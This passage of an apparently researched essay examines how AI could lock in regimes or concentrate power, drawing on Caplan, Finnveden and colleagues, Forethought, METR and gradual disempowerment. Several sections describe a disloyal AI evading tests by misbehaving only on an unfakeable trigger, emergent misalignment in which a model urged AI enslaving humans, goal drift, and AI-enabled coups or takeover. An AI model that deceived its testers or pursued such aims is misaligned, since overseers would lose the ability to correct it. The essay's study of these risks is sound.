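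Other regimes survived their founders, but later leaders abandoned the founders' aims. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Khrushchev then killed far fewer people than Stalin had and freed most of the slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised China's farms. Gorbachev took office in 1985, and his moderate reforms led to the end of the Soviet Union six years later. Caplan points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good, which counts against the view that communism ended because it was unworkable. He thinks totalitarian rule ended because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain it, and that the Politburo could have saved the Soviet Union by considering only hard-liners for the top post.

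Securing a successor faithful to the founder might have been difficult. *A Hard Act to Follow* (Torigian, 2023) disputes the usual account of how Khrushchev and Deng won power, and Torigian's book on their struggles is called *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*. A contest decided by those three things does not reliably select the candidate most faithful to the founder.

Caplan thinks new leaders softened mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were the most likely to travel and see this for themselves. A regime could cut off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it would stop learning from other countries and fall behind them. A world government would not face this choice, because there would be no other countries to envy or fear. Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government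 will arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country remains. He admits these are guesses, but they show how much his concern depends on whether other countries remain.

### Would rulers last longer if they did not age?

Stalin sponsored research into extending his own life. According to 80,000 Hours, Caplan gave an 80 per cent chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if the research had succeeded. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher interviewed on the 80,000 Hours podcast, disagreed. He had used records of political leaders to estimate how ageing affects their chance of losing power, and found that without ageing the average dictator would rule for roughly 16 years instead of 12. Other members of the ruling group usually remove a dictator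 before old age ends his rule.

Regimes also usually survive a dictator's death in office. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports on a study by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime survived through the following year in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent when the leader left another way. The pair wrote for Good Authority that coups occurred in 6 per cent of the years in which a leader died in office, against 32 per cent after other exits.

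These findings are more compatible with Caplan's argument than they seem. The Soviet regime outlived Stalin by 38 years, and the Chinese Communist Party still governs, so a record of regime survival counts both successions as successes. But Caplan asks whether the successors kept the founders' aims, and they did not. Ageing leaders may therefore be little threat to a party's hold on office but a serious threat to its creed. An average can also hide a few rulers who would last for centuries and account for most of the danger.

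The average age of dictators has already risen from 55 in 1950 to 65, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, Nyrup attributes the rise mostly to longer lives and to dictators' growing skill at avoiding removal.

### Inventions, revolts and surveillance

New technology has upset settled societies as well. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Finnveden and colleagues think such shocks would stop once a society had invented everything important. The shocks might stop mattering earlier if one group were so far ahead that no invention could help a rival catch up.

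Revolts take two forms. In one, soldiers or police turn against the regime or stand aside while others attack it. In the other, the rebels win even though the regime's forces stay loyal. AI could prevent the first by replacing the soldiers and police, and the second by making the regime overwhelmingly strong.

*The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz) found that coups had become less common since the Cold War and that popular protest was bringing down more autocrats. AI already helps governments curb protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of unrest across China with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI. Unrest led officials to buy more of the technology, and the purchases reduced later unrest.

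This is good evidence that AI can help a regime control crowds for a few years, but it is less clear that AI makes the regime last longer. Caplan argues that totalitarian governments were already very stable as long as their leaders believed in them, and that jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep a country afraid. The greater threat came from secret sceptics inside the party, whom street cameras would not expose. He worries more about brain scans that could detect such people and genetic tests that could keep them out. An institution that replaced its officials with AI would not need this screening.

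### Keeping the founders' aims on record

People who write a constitution cannot answer questions about it after they die. Finnveden and colleagues give the Bible as an example of the same problem, because its writers left too little information for anyone to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technology has created.

Finnveden and colleagues propose storing minds as well as texts. If whole-brain emulation (making a working digital copy of a human brain) becomes possible, the institution could preserve its founders and ask them about each new case. Otherwise, an AI system could question the founders at length about how to apply their rules in unusual situations. Such a system could preserve a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a religion, a commitment to democratic decisions, or a promise always to do what some group of people would have wanted.

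In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution in place of the Supreme Court. Every military and police robot would also be built to obey the constitution and to consult the ghosts whenever its meaning was disputed.

Stored data decays, so the institution would keep several copies and follow the majority. Suppose each copy of an item has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong when at least two are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. The middle column below extends this calculation to more copies, and the last column adds a 0.1 per cent chance of a flaw that makes every copy wrong at once.

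| Number of copies | Chance that the majority is wrong, independent errors only | Chance with the shared flaw added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.100% |

If errors in different copies are independent, adding a few copies makes storage much more reliable. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being damaged in a year, and the institution compares the copies every year and repairs any that disagree. With five copies, a majority would almost certainly be damaged in the same year at some point in a million years. With eleven, the chance of this would be about 0.04 per cent. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with less storage, and similar methods can correct errors during computation.

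It is fair to assume that small hardware faults affect each copy independently, but a meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it. The institution would therefore keep its copies far apart and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

None of this protects judgement. A constitution might give every citizen one vote, and centuries later a citizen might make a thousand digital copies of herself. Error correction would preserve the founders' rule exactly, but would not settle how many votes she has. A thousand identical AI judges would share any blind spot in their training, so their unanimous verdict would be little more reliable than one judge's opinion. The last column of the table shows this case, where extra copies stop helping.

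### Keeping the AI staff loyal

The institution also needs AI systems that will try to carry out its aims. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI do this reliably, but Finnveden and colleagues think a ruling institution would find it easier than most developers do. It could use AI of roughly human ability, which is easier to check than superintelligence. It could accept slow and expensive methods, because it could ban any competitor that used faster ones. And the systems' values would not have to match the founders' exactly, since even imperfectly matched systems might preserve those values better than successive human generations would.

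The AI systems may cause harm only by accident. An AI administrator may misjudge a harvest, for example, but it must never look for ways to bring the institution down.

Even a well-made system might change with experience. Value drift is unintended change over time in what a person, an AI system or an institution pursues. People's values change under social pressure, with age, with hunger and when they hear new arguments. AI need not share most of these weaknesses, but it would have to keep learning about the world to be useful. If its values are mixed in with its other knowledge, as human values seem to be, learning new things could change them.

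Finnveden and colleagues would limit how long each system has to drift. Systems that do routine work could frequently return to a tested earlier state. A researcher who needed years of experience could work under supervisors who knew less about the subject and so had less chance to drift. For important decisions, the institution would start several fresh copies of the original judge, brief each one differently, and let them argue and vote. If their verdicts depended on the order of the arguments, that would be a sign that something had gone wrong.

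The institution would also test its AI staff in simulated crises and try to read their internal computations. A disloyal system could defeat the simulations by misbehaving only when it saw something the testers could not fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose supervising any system that faces a situation it was never tested on, and reading its computations. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for sufficiently transparent AI could eventually build it.

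Frequent resets and invasive tests could be a moral disaster if the AI systems can suffer. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this and note that unscrupulous rulers might use the methods anyway.

### Defending the institution

The plan so far protects the institution only from its own decay. To deal with enemies, Finnveden and colleagues assume what they call a dominant institution, one that has uncontested military and economic power and acts to keep that power. Loyal AI systems would run its army, power stations and factories, so workers could not stop it by striking. Rebels would have to do active harm, which the institution could watch for.

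At the prices Finnveden and colleagues cite, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. Giving each of eight billion people a full-time AI observer would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy in 2022. But the price of computing has fallen 6-fold to 300-fold per decade. If it fell 10-fold per decade, the observers would cost $0.7 trillion a year after thirty years, and AI might have made the economy far larger by then.

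They doubt that the institution would need to watch everyone so closely. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle parts of space that it did not control. They are most uncertain about computer security, because a single attack might disable a centralised system everywhere at once.

Natural disasters look like a smaller problem. Ord estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that rate stayed constant, humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. But the main global threat from asteroids and supervolcanoes is dust that blocks the sun and kills crops. AI systems do not need food, and could run on nuclear power until the dust settled.

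### How sure the argument is

Finnveden and colleagues are confident in their arguments about storing information and defending a dominant institution, and less certain about whether AI systems can be kept loyal. They know of no credible objection that rules out complete stability, but they cannot show that they have identified every source of drift.

They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop developing. To last trillions of years, it would have to leave before the sun makes the planet uninhabitable, which requires more technology than people have now, and perhaps meet equally powerful aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be made to last that long, and that the idea deserves a probability of at least 20 per cent.

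They claim that such an institution is feasible, but say little about how likely anyone is to build one. The claim also assumes that AGI exists, that someone solves the easier alignment problem, and that either one power dominates the world or most of the world's powers agree to set the institution up. If alignment fails, they think power would probably pass to AI systems with unintended aims, whose rule might be equally hard to reverse.

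### Reaching permanence by stages

MacAskill points out in his Forethought essay that rulers have often tried to make their creeds permanent. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. But a ruler's death could easily undo such efforts. In England, Mary I burned Protestants and made everyone attend Catholic Mass, but after she died, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics.

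MacAskill describes three ways technology could remove that obstacle. The first is immortality. He imagines Stalin copying his own mind and giving a copy every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. But as Finnveden and colleagues point out, people care especially about their own happiness and status, so copies of one person could come into conflict. A government of Stalin's copies might be less stable than MacAskill suggests, since each copy would want power as much as Stalin did.

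Rulers who accepted death could instead design successors who shared their values. The same power could entrench the morality of the day even in a democracy. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents who made sure their children agreed with them would end it.

People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious believer could make his faith immune to evidence, or a party member could prove her loyalty by making it irrevocable. Some preferences would be self-sustaining. For example, someone who chose to obey a teacher, and to keep wanting to obey him, would have no reason to reverse the choice later. Such changes matter politically when the people who make them hold power for a long time.

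A regime could acquire these tools gradually. MacAskill calls this idea lock-in escape velocity: rulers use each secure period to prepare for a longer one. Suppose a government has a 10 per cent chance of falling in its first decade. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per decade, its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 0.003 per cent. If each period is twice as long as the one before but still carries a 10 per cent risk, the government has about a 17 per cent chance of lasting 1.3 million years. If the risk also halves each period, that chance rises to about 81 per cent and hardly falls over later periods. A permanent regime therefore needs its total risk to keep shrinking from each period to the next, longer one. That is a strong assumption, although even the second case could produce an extraordinarily long rule.

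Rulers could decide what to make permanent in stages, first securing their own positions, then fixing a few laws, and settling on a whole way of life much later. Finnveden and colleagues add that even leaders with no interest in the distant future might begin this process. AI could compress centuries of wars and inventions into a few years, so leaders might need unusually stable institutions just to stay in power, or alive, for the rest of their natural lives. Once they had built these institutions, making them last much longer might take little extra effort.

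### What could still change it

Recent experiments suggest that goal drift is a problem in current AI systems. Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave AI agents a goal and then exposed them to pressure to pursue a different one (*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, 2025). The best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal through more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, but every model tested drifted to some degree.

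Learning one narrow skill can have wider effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and recommended that AI enslave humans, producing such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a set of questions the researchers had selected. This supports the worry that an AI system's values are mixed in with everything else it learns. However, neither experiment involved a system designed for stability, and an institution that spotted such a change could delete the altered model and restore the original. Changes too slow or too subtle for the supervisors to notice would be harder to correct.

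Restoring the original does not help when the world has changed. Most aims depend on concepts such as "citizen", "death" or "democracy", and an AI system may come to understand the world in terms that no longer match them, which researchers call an ontological crisis. A restored judge would first have to learn about the new world, and whoever taught it could influence its verdict. The institution could reduce this influence, but not eliminate it, by briefing several copies in different ways and comparing their verdicts.

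A sufficiently fearful institution could avoid the problem by preventing change. It could choose a safe but mediocre answer to every hard case, forbid philosophy, and stop technological progress if necessary. Finnveden and colleagues write that even incoherent values could survive if nobody examined them. But the institution might never learn to leave Earth, and it would be helpless against a more advanced rival.

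Hanson's worry about decay applies here too, because an institution run by AI would partly consist of large computer programs. If it kept adapting, it might become as tangled as an old legal code. Resetting it would remove the tangle but also erase whatever it had learned since the last reset, so it could avoid decay completely only by giving up adaptation.

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in human history, regards lock-in as one of the weaker parts of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he expects technology to reduce several old sources of change, including death, generational turnover, natural disasters and governments' limited knowledge of what their subjects do. He thinks competition between societies is the source of change most likely to last. Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, had criticised him on this point, arguing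 that rival societies would keep attacking one another and that the hardest-working and most aggressive beings would come to fill the galaxy.

Karnofsky replies that competition might end too. The first society to develop advanced AI could gain a lead equivalent to several centuries of progress, rivals could agree to divide up space, or settlements might prove easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill adds that two countries could build their AI armies to obey a treaty, if each could inspect the other's systems. In that case, a permanent arrangement would not need a single ruler. Karnofsky also notes that a galaxy shaped by competition would be predictable in important ways, because competition would select for the same kinds of beings everywhere.

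Karnofsky allows that people might instead deliberately preserve diversity and unpredictability. But he suspects that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a society can always lock itself in later but may never be able to undo it. This is the previous section's model with an exit rate of almost zero. He says he is "far from confident" in his thinking on the subject.

Moral convergence would also weaken the argument. Finnveden and colleagues claim that an institution could preserve any of a wide variety of aims, but they allow that institutions that took philosophy seriously might all reach the same moral views. A company-run world and a state-run world could then end up with the same aims whatever their founders wanted, and only institutions that refused to pursue certain questions could keep different aims for ever. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few would refuse, but an institution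 that cared more about its founders' creed than about being right would have good reason to.

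## Would the first company or government to build AGI come to rule?

An institution designed never to change would need a founder powerful enough to set it up, and the first organisation to build AGI might be that powerful. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that this organisation could become a world government in practice, without a treaty, an election or a declared war. Forethought published the argument as work in progress and treats this outcome as one of several possibilities. Instead, AGI might change little at first, AI with unintended aims might take over, or countries might agree on a sensible joint response.

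The argument assumes that someone has solved alignment. It then has three premises.

1. The first AGI project decides whom its AI obeys.
2. An intelligence explosion gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, a technological and other lead large enough to dominate the world.
3. What happens next is then the project's choice.

Even if all three are true, the project might not rule, because it could choose to give its power away.

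### Whom the AI would obey

AI companies write constitutions or model specifications that describe how their models should behave. No such document covers every case, so someone has to decide the cases it leaves open, and someone has to be able to amend it. Forethought thinks the most obvious arrangement would give both powers to the governing board of the project that builds AGI. The board's control would then extend to later systems, since the project would use its AGI to build them and could give them the same instructions.

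This is only a default, and a legislature could change it in advance by passing a law that required the AI to refuse illegal orders from anyone. The premise also treats the project as a single actor, whereas Michels's work on parties and unions suggests asking who controls it from within. A board may hold formal authority while the chief executive, or a few engineers who run the training, determine whom the AI learns to obey. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) names three risk factors for a seizure of power: an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access by a few people to the most dangerous capabilities.

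If alignment failed, no human would decide whom the AI obeyed, and it would matter much less whether a company or a government had built it.

### How three months could become thirty

The second premise holds only if the leading project pulls far ahead of its rivals. As of June 2026, no company had done so. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for about two years, and that she found ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable.

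Cotra worries that a gap of a few months could become enormous if progress sped up. Suppose two companies improve their AI at the same pace, one three months behind the other. On 1 January the leader's AI becomes good enough to speed up the company's research tenfold, and the follower's AI reaches the same point on 1 April. The leader is still only three months ahead by the calendar, but in those months it has made as much progress as it would have made in thirty at the old pace.

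The table extends the example to other cases, assuming that the speed-up arrives all at once and then stays constant. Gaps are measured in months of progress at the old pace.

| Speed-up | One-month lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 times | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 times | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| 50 times | 50 | 150 | 300 |

A thirty-month lead is somewhat longer than the gap between the AI of October 2023 and that of October 2025. It would be a large advantage in research or hacking, but it would not obviously be enough to defeat a country with an army and nuclear weapons. It might matter more if one side's AI went from human ability to far beyond it in that time.

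Forethought thinks the outcome depends on how fast progress becomes, how long it stays that fast, and how much the first project to build AGI can do without outsiders. A project that still had to buy its chips abroad, for instance, would be easy to interrupt. If all three favoured the project, Forethought thinks it might quickly automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise its own army, disarm every other military without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It admits that this is speculative but thinks nobody can yet rule it out.

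### How fast AI research is speeding up

The best public evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power and staff numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

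The estimate is uncertain. The main measurement behind it, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate on an index of benchmark scores (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, making its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

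METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. The feedback that an intelligence explosion requires has therefore probably begun. It is still weak, because even when the pace doubles, a three-month lead is worth only six months of progress at the earlier pace. The estimate compares Anthropic mainly with its own past. If its rivals are speeding up just as much and at about the same time, none of them is pulling ahead.

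### Reasons to expect a slower transition

Much of AI research is not coding, so faster coding speeds up only part of it. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and the other half choosing what to try, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes her coding ten times faster, she gets about 1.8 times as much work done, and even instantaneous coding would only double her output. Readers raised this point when discussing an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, of how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic. One reader's team had found that AI let it test more product ideas at lower cost, but it found good ones about as often as before.

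This objection is strongest against today's AI. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". An AI that could also choose the experiments and interpret the results would remove much of the human bottleneck. The experiments would still take time and computing power, which would slow an AI researcher as much as a human one.

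Benchmark scores may also overstate progress. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Chan and Huamani report METR's caution that the acceleration might be limited to tasks a computer can grade and not extend to messier work. Governing, fighting wars and running an economy are mostly messier work. They also need factories, power stations and machines, which take time to build even with perfect designs. Forethought's list of possible futures includes one in which bottlenecks greatly slow progress, competitors soon catch up, and governments cope without much difficulty.

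However, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In an interview, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson, who has written on AI-enabled coups, put the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years at about 50 per cent. That is a personal judgement, and even an intelligence explosion might leave several companies close together. The second premise could be true, but nothing measured so far comes near the speed it requires.

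### Could anyone stop the leader?

Other countries might see a decisive advantage coming and act before it arrived. Forethought expects that the prospect of a world government would tempt countries outside the project to steal its model, take shortcuts on safety or attack its facilities. They could also threaten war, or withhold components needed to make advanced chips, until the leading country shared its model. This pressure would work only while that country still needed the chips or feared war.

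Forethought proposes that the project offer excluded countries a large share of the benefits and credible assurances that it would respect their sovereignty. But if the project had a decisive advantage, nobody could hold it to its promises, just as nobody can hold Olson's autocrat to his.

A project that nobody could stop might still not want to rule. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar point against the theory that AI agents would try to take over. He accepts that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, but denies that the agent would therefore pursue power no matter what it had to give up, since agents have several goals and are not always willing to sacrifice the rest for one. Claiming that the agent would seek total and permanent control goes further still. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his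 goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

His objection also applies reasonably well to companies and governments, since most people who work for them do not want to rule the world. But if a reluctant project did nothing, a less scrupulous rival might build superintelligence a few months later, a problem that a reluctant bank robber does not have. To prevent this, the project would have to stop every rival, and an organisation that can do that already has much of the power that defines a singleton. Nozick's dominant association gained its monopoly in a similar way, by forbidding others to use methods it considered dangerous.

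Forethought mentions that the project could instead give its power away, by publishing the model or handing it to political leaders. Publishing the model would also make it available to anyone who wanted to misuse it. If the project began as a company, handing the model to political leaders would replace the company's rule with a government's.

### A company and a government compared

Of the possible builders of AGI, Forethought considers a private company the least likely to end up ruling, because it starts out under a government with far more armed force. That government can watch the company and, if it grows too powerful, take control of it or threaten to. There is also a large gap in wealth. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns as much as 1 per cent of the world's income, although no country earns more than a quarter. A government that runs its own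 AGI project has no government above it, so only other countries can restrain it from outside.

A government's ability to use force helps only if it acts in time. Parliament imposed its first major controls on the East India Company eight years after the company acquired the revenues of Bengal, and an intelligence explosion might allow only months. The American government has so far preferred to let AI companies police themselves. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a "morally binding" commitment that company executives and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The commitment left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties.

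In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) report that since then a US body called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October, commissioned an assessment of AI risk and asked for an incident-reporting system. These steps fall far short of seizing a company. But no AI company has yet openly threatened the government's power, so the government's restraint so far is weak evidence of what it would do if one did.

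A government has to know what a company has built before it can act. A company can use its best models privately for months, and it largely controls what outsiders learn about them. Anthropic invited METR in, but it had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. It also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

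In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the company's August report understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Secrecy is a danger whether a company or a government builds AGI. A government can search a company's offices and force it to disclose more, but it can also classify its own work, and few people outside a secret national project would be able to question it. Those who run such a project mainly have to hide it from legislators, judges and foreign spies.

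An elected government has a much better claim to power than a company's chief executive or largest shareholders. Forethought relies heavily on this, and adds that democracy is the best approach to political power yet tried. But an elected government has a mandate only from its own citizens. Americans make up about 4 per cent of humanity, so an American project that came to rule the world would have no mandate from the other 96 per cent. This is one reason Forethought would prefer several democracies to run the project together.

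Corporate boards exist to oversee businesses, and nobody has tested them as a restraint on political power. Forethought warns that a chief executive with AGI could outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, power over the world would go to the largest shareholders, who probably represent a small fraction of society.

Courts, legislatures and elections in democracies have also depended on people's willingness to carry out orders. A LessWrong essay, also called *Extreme power concentration*, points out that soldiers could refuse to fight and officials could work slowly, whereas AI agents might be far more loyal. A president who no longer needed soldiers or officials could defy a court with less risk. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar discussed possible safeguards, including making sure that several branches of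 government have access to the best AI, so that a court or legislature would not face the executive without it.

### Two rules for AI companies

Cotra worries that a company could escape its government's control by making itself indispensable. If its AI were far better than everyone else's, only that AI could protect people from others misusing it, and the police and armed forces would have to rely on it. If the company had also trained its AI to obey the chief executive, she writes, it would be as though foreign double agents ran the whole US government. A company might also keep its best AI off the market and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the American military.

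One response would be to keep several companies level. Cotra doubts that anyone could arrange this precisely, and a closer race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe. She is more interested in two legal requirements. The first would make a company offer for sale any model it used internally. The second would make it train its models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that made it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them differently.

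The first rule would weaken the second premise of Forethought's argument. Competitors could use the leader's best model to speed up their own research, so a short lead would be less likely to grow into a long one. The leader might still own more computing power and run many more copies of the model. Criminals and hostile governments might also buy access. A company that thought a model too dangerous to sell would have to stop using it, which could be sensible but would also slow any safety research that depended on the model.

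The second rule affects the first premise because the project would no longer decide whom its AI obeyed. The rule protects people only as well as the law does. A ruler who controlled the legislature and the courts could change what the law required, and the AI would then enforce the change. During a very fast transition, legislators might also be too slow to write rules for unforeseen situations.

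Both rules would need a third party to check compliance. METR's experience suggests that an invitation from the company is not enough. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access, and an inspector with a legal right of entry would not have that worry.

### The case against government control

A commenter, Linch, replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch might then control the release of new models and decide what aims companies trained them to pursue, which Linch thought would bring its own dangers of concentrated power. Forethought also expects the relevant government to intervene if a private company builds AGI first, and fears that the resulting project would be rushed and involve no other countries. It would prefer governments to plan such a project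 in advance.

But nationalisation would remove the main check on a private project. A company that abuses its AI is still subject to a government with police, courts and an army. A government that abused the decisive AI would be harder to stop, because it would have those powers itself, there would be no authority above it, and its own citizens might have lost the means to resist.

Control of AI could also change how a government works internally. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI eliminates those constraints. A president cannot read every file or supervise every official, but a loyal AI system could do both on the president's behalf, leaving officials far less room to use their own judgement.

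These objections are reasons not to put the most powerful AI under one executive, but they do not rule out inspections, legal limits on what AI may do, or shared control by several branches or countries. A government could also regulate private developers without running one itself, which would leave two organisations able to restrain each other. That protection would fail if the head of government and the head of the leading company joined forces.

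### What the odds might be

Such an alliance is one of the two largest risks identified in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay for Forethought's newsletter by a writer who posts as nonplus (2026). The other is that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Overall, nonplus estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 percentage points of this, while most of the risk involves a head of government.

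Both figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that someone solves alignment. A reader who put the chance of both at 50 per cent would get about 11.5 per cent from this source overall, and 4 per cent from company leaders acting alone. The ranges are wide, and they come from a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The model makes the judgements easier to examine but adds no evidence.

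The company share is low because, as Forethought argues, a company would have to get past a government able to see the danger and stop it. Anyone who doubts that the government would notice the danger, or act on it, has reason to raise the estimate.

The 23 per cent is also not the chance that the first AGI project comes to rule. If a group of democracies built AGI, governed the world and stayed answerable to their voters, Forethought's prediction would have come true, but far more than 25 people would share control. Conversely, an autocrat might take over after another country had built AGI first. Rule by one organisation could therefore be more likely than rule by a tiny group, but much of its danger depends on how many people share control.

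### Losing control without a ruler

Humanity could also lose control without any person or organisation gaining it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how small improvements in AI could erode human influence over the economy, the state and culture, even if no person or machine set out to seize power. They argue that these systems have served human interests reasonably well only because they needed people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, for example, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.

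As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at one task after another, managers and officials face pressure to involve fewer people. A company that keeps its human staff may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that waits for human committees may fall behind one that lets AI decide. Leaders who resist eventually lose their positions to others who don't.

Losses in one area then make the others harder to defend. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but the companies that profit from automation would have growing wealth to spend on influencing politicians and public opinion. If they succeeded, they would become richer and more influential still. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would also have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered, because its revenue would depend less on their work.

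The essay *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* distinguishes a possible outcome in which a few actors hold most power from one in which power remains spread among many actors, none of them human. Only the first could produce a singleton, but the second might be just as hard to correct, because citizens would have no ruler to remove. If they replaced their government, the new one might face the same competition and make the same choices.

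Thorstad's objection has little force here because the process does not require any AI to want power. Kulveit and colleagues consider a different objection, that people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They reply that this might fail because the institutions people would use to resist would be under the same pressures.

This account of why institutions serve people may be too narrow. Rich democracies pay pensions to millions of people whose labour they no longer need, partly because pensioners vote. If AI systems reliably did what elected governments told them to do, citizens might likewise vote themselves a share of what AI produced. But today's pension systems grew up in countries that needed most of their citizens to work at some point in their lives, so they are poor evidence that voting would remain as effective in a country that never needed most of its citizens.

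A world authority could limit how far countries and companies replaced people with machines, so that none had to slow down alone. But to enforce the limit, it would need the power to inspect and overrule all of them, and that kind of power makes a singleton dangerous.

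## Intelsat and the proposals for who should own AGI

If the first organisation to build AGI might come to rule, its owners and charter matter long before it succeeds. Forethought's preferred precedent is the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites. The United States had the technology and money to build that network alone, but it founded Intelsat with other countries in 1964 and took a majority of the votes. It also promised to renegotiate later, on terms that would probably suit it less, and it kept that promise.

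### A majority that the United States gave up

Intelsat came out of the space race. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that in April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the race. He soon committed the country to a moon landing and to a satellite network that would reach poor countries as well as rich ones. The telephone company AT&T planned its own network, but officials expected it to concentrate on the profitable traffic between America and Europe. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with foreign partners.

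European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they bargained for the best deal they could get. The United States kept the talks out of the United Nations, where it expected poorer countries to want one vote per country. The parties signed an agreement only two years after Congress acted, partly because they called the terms interim and left their hardest disagreements for later.

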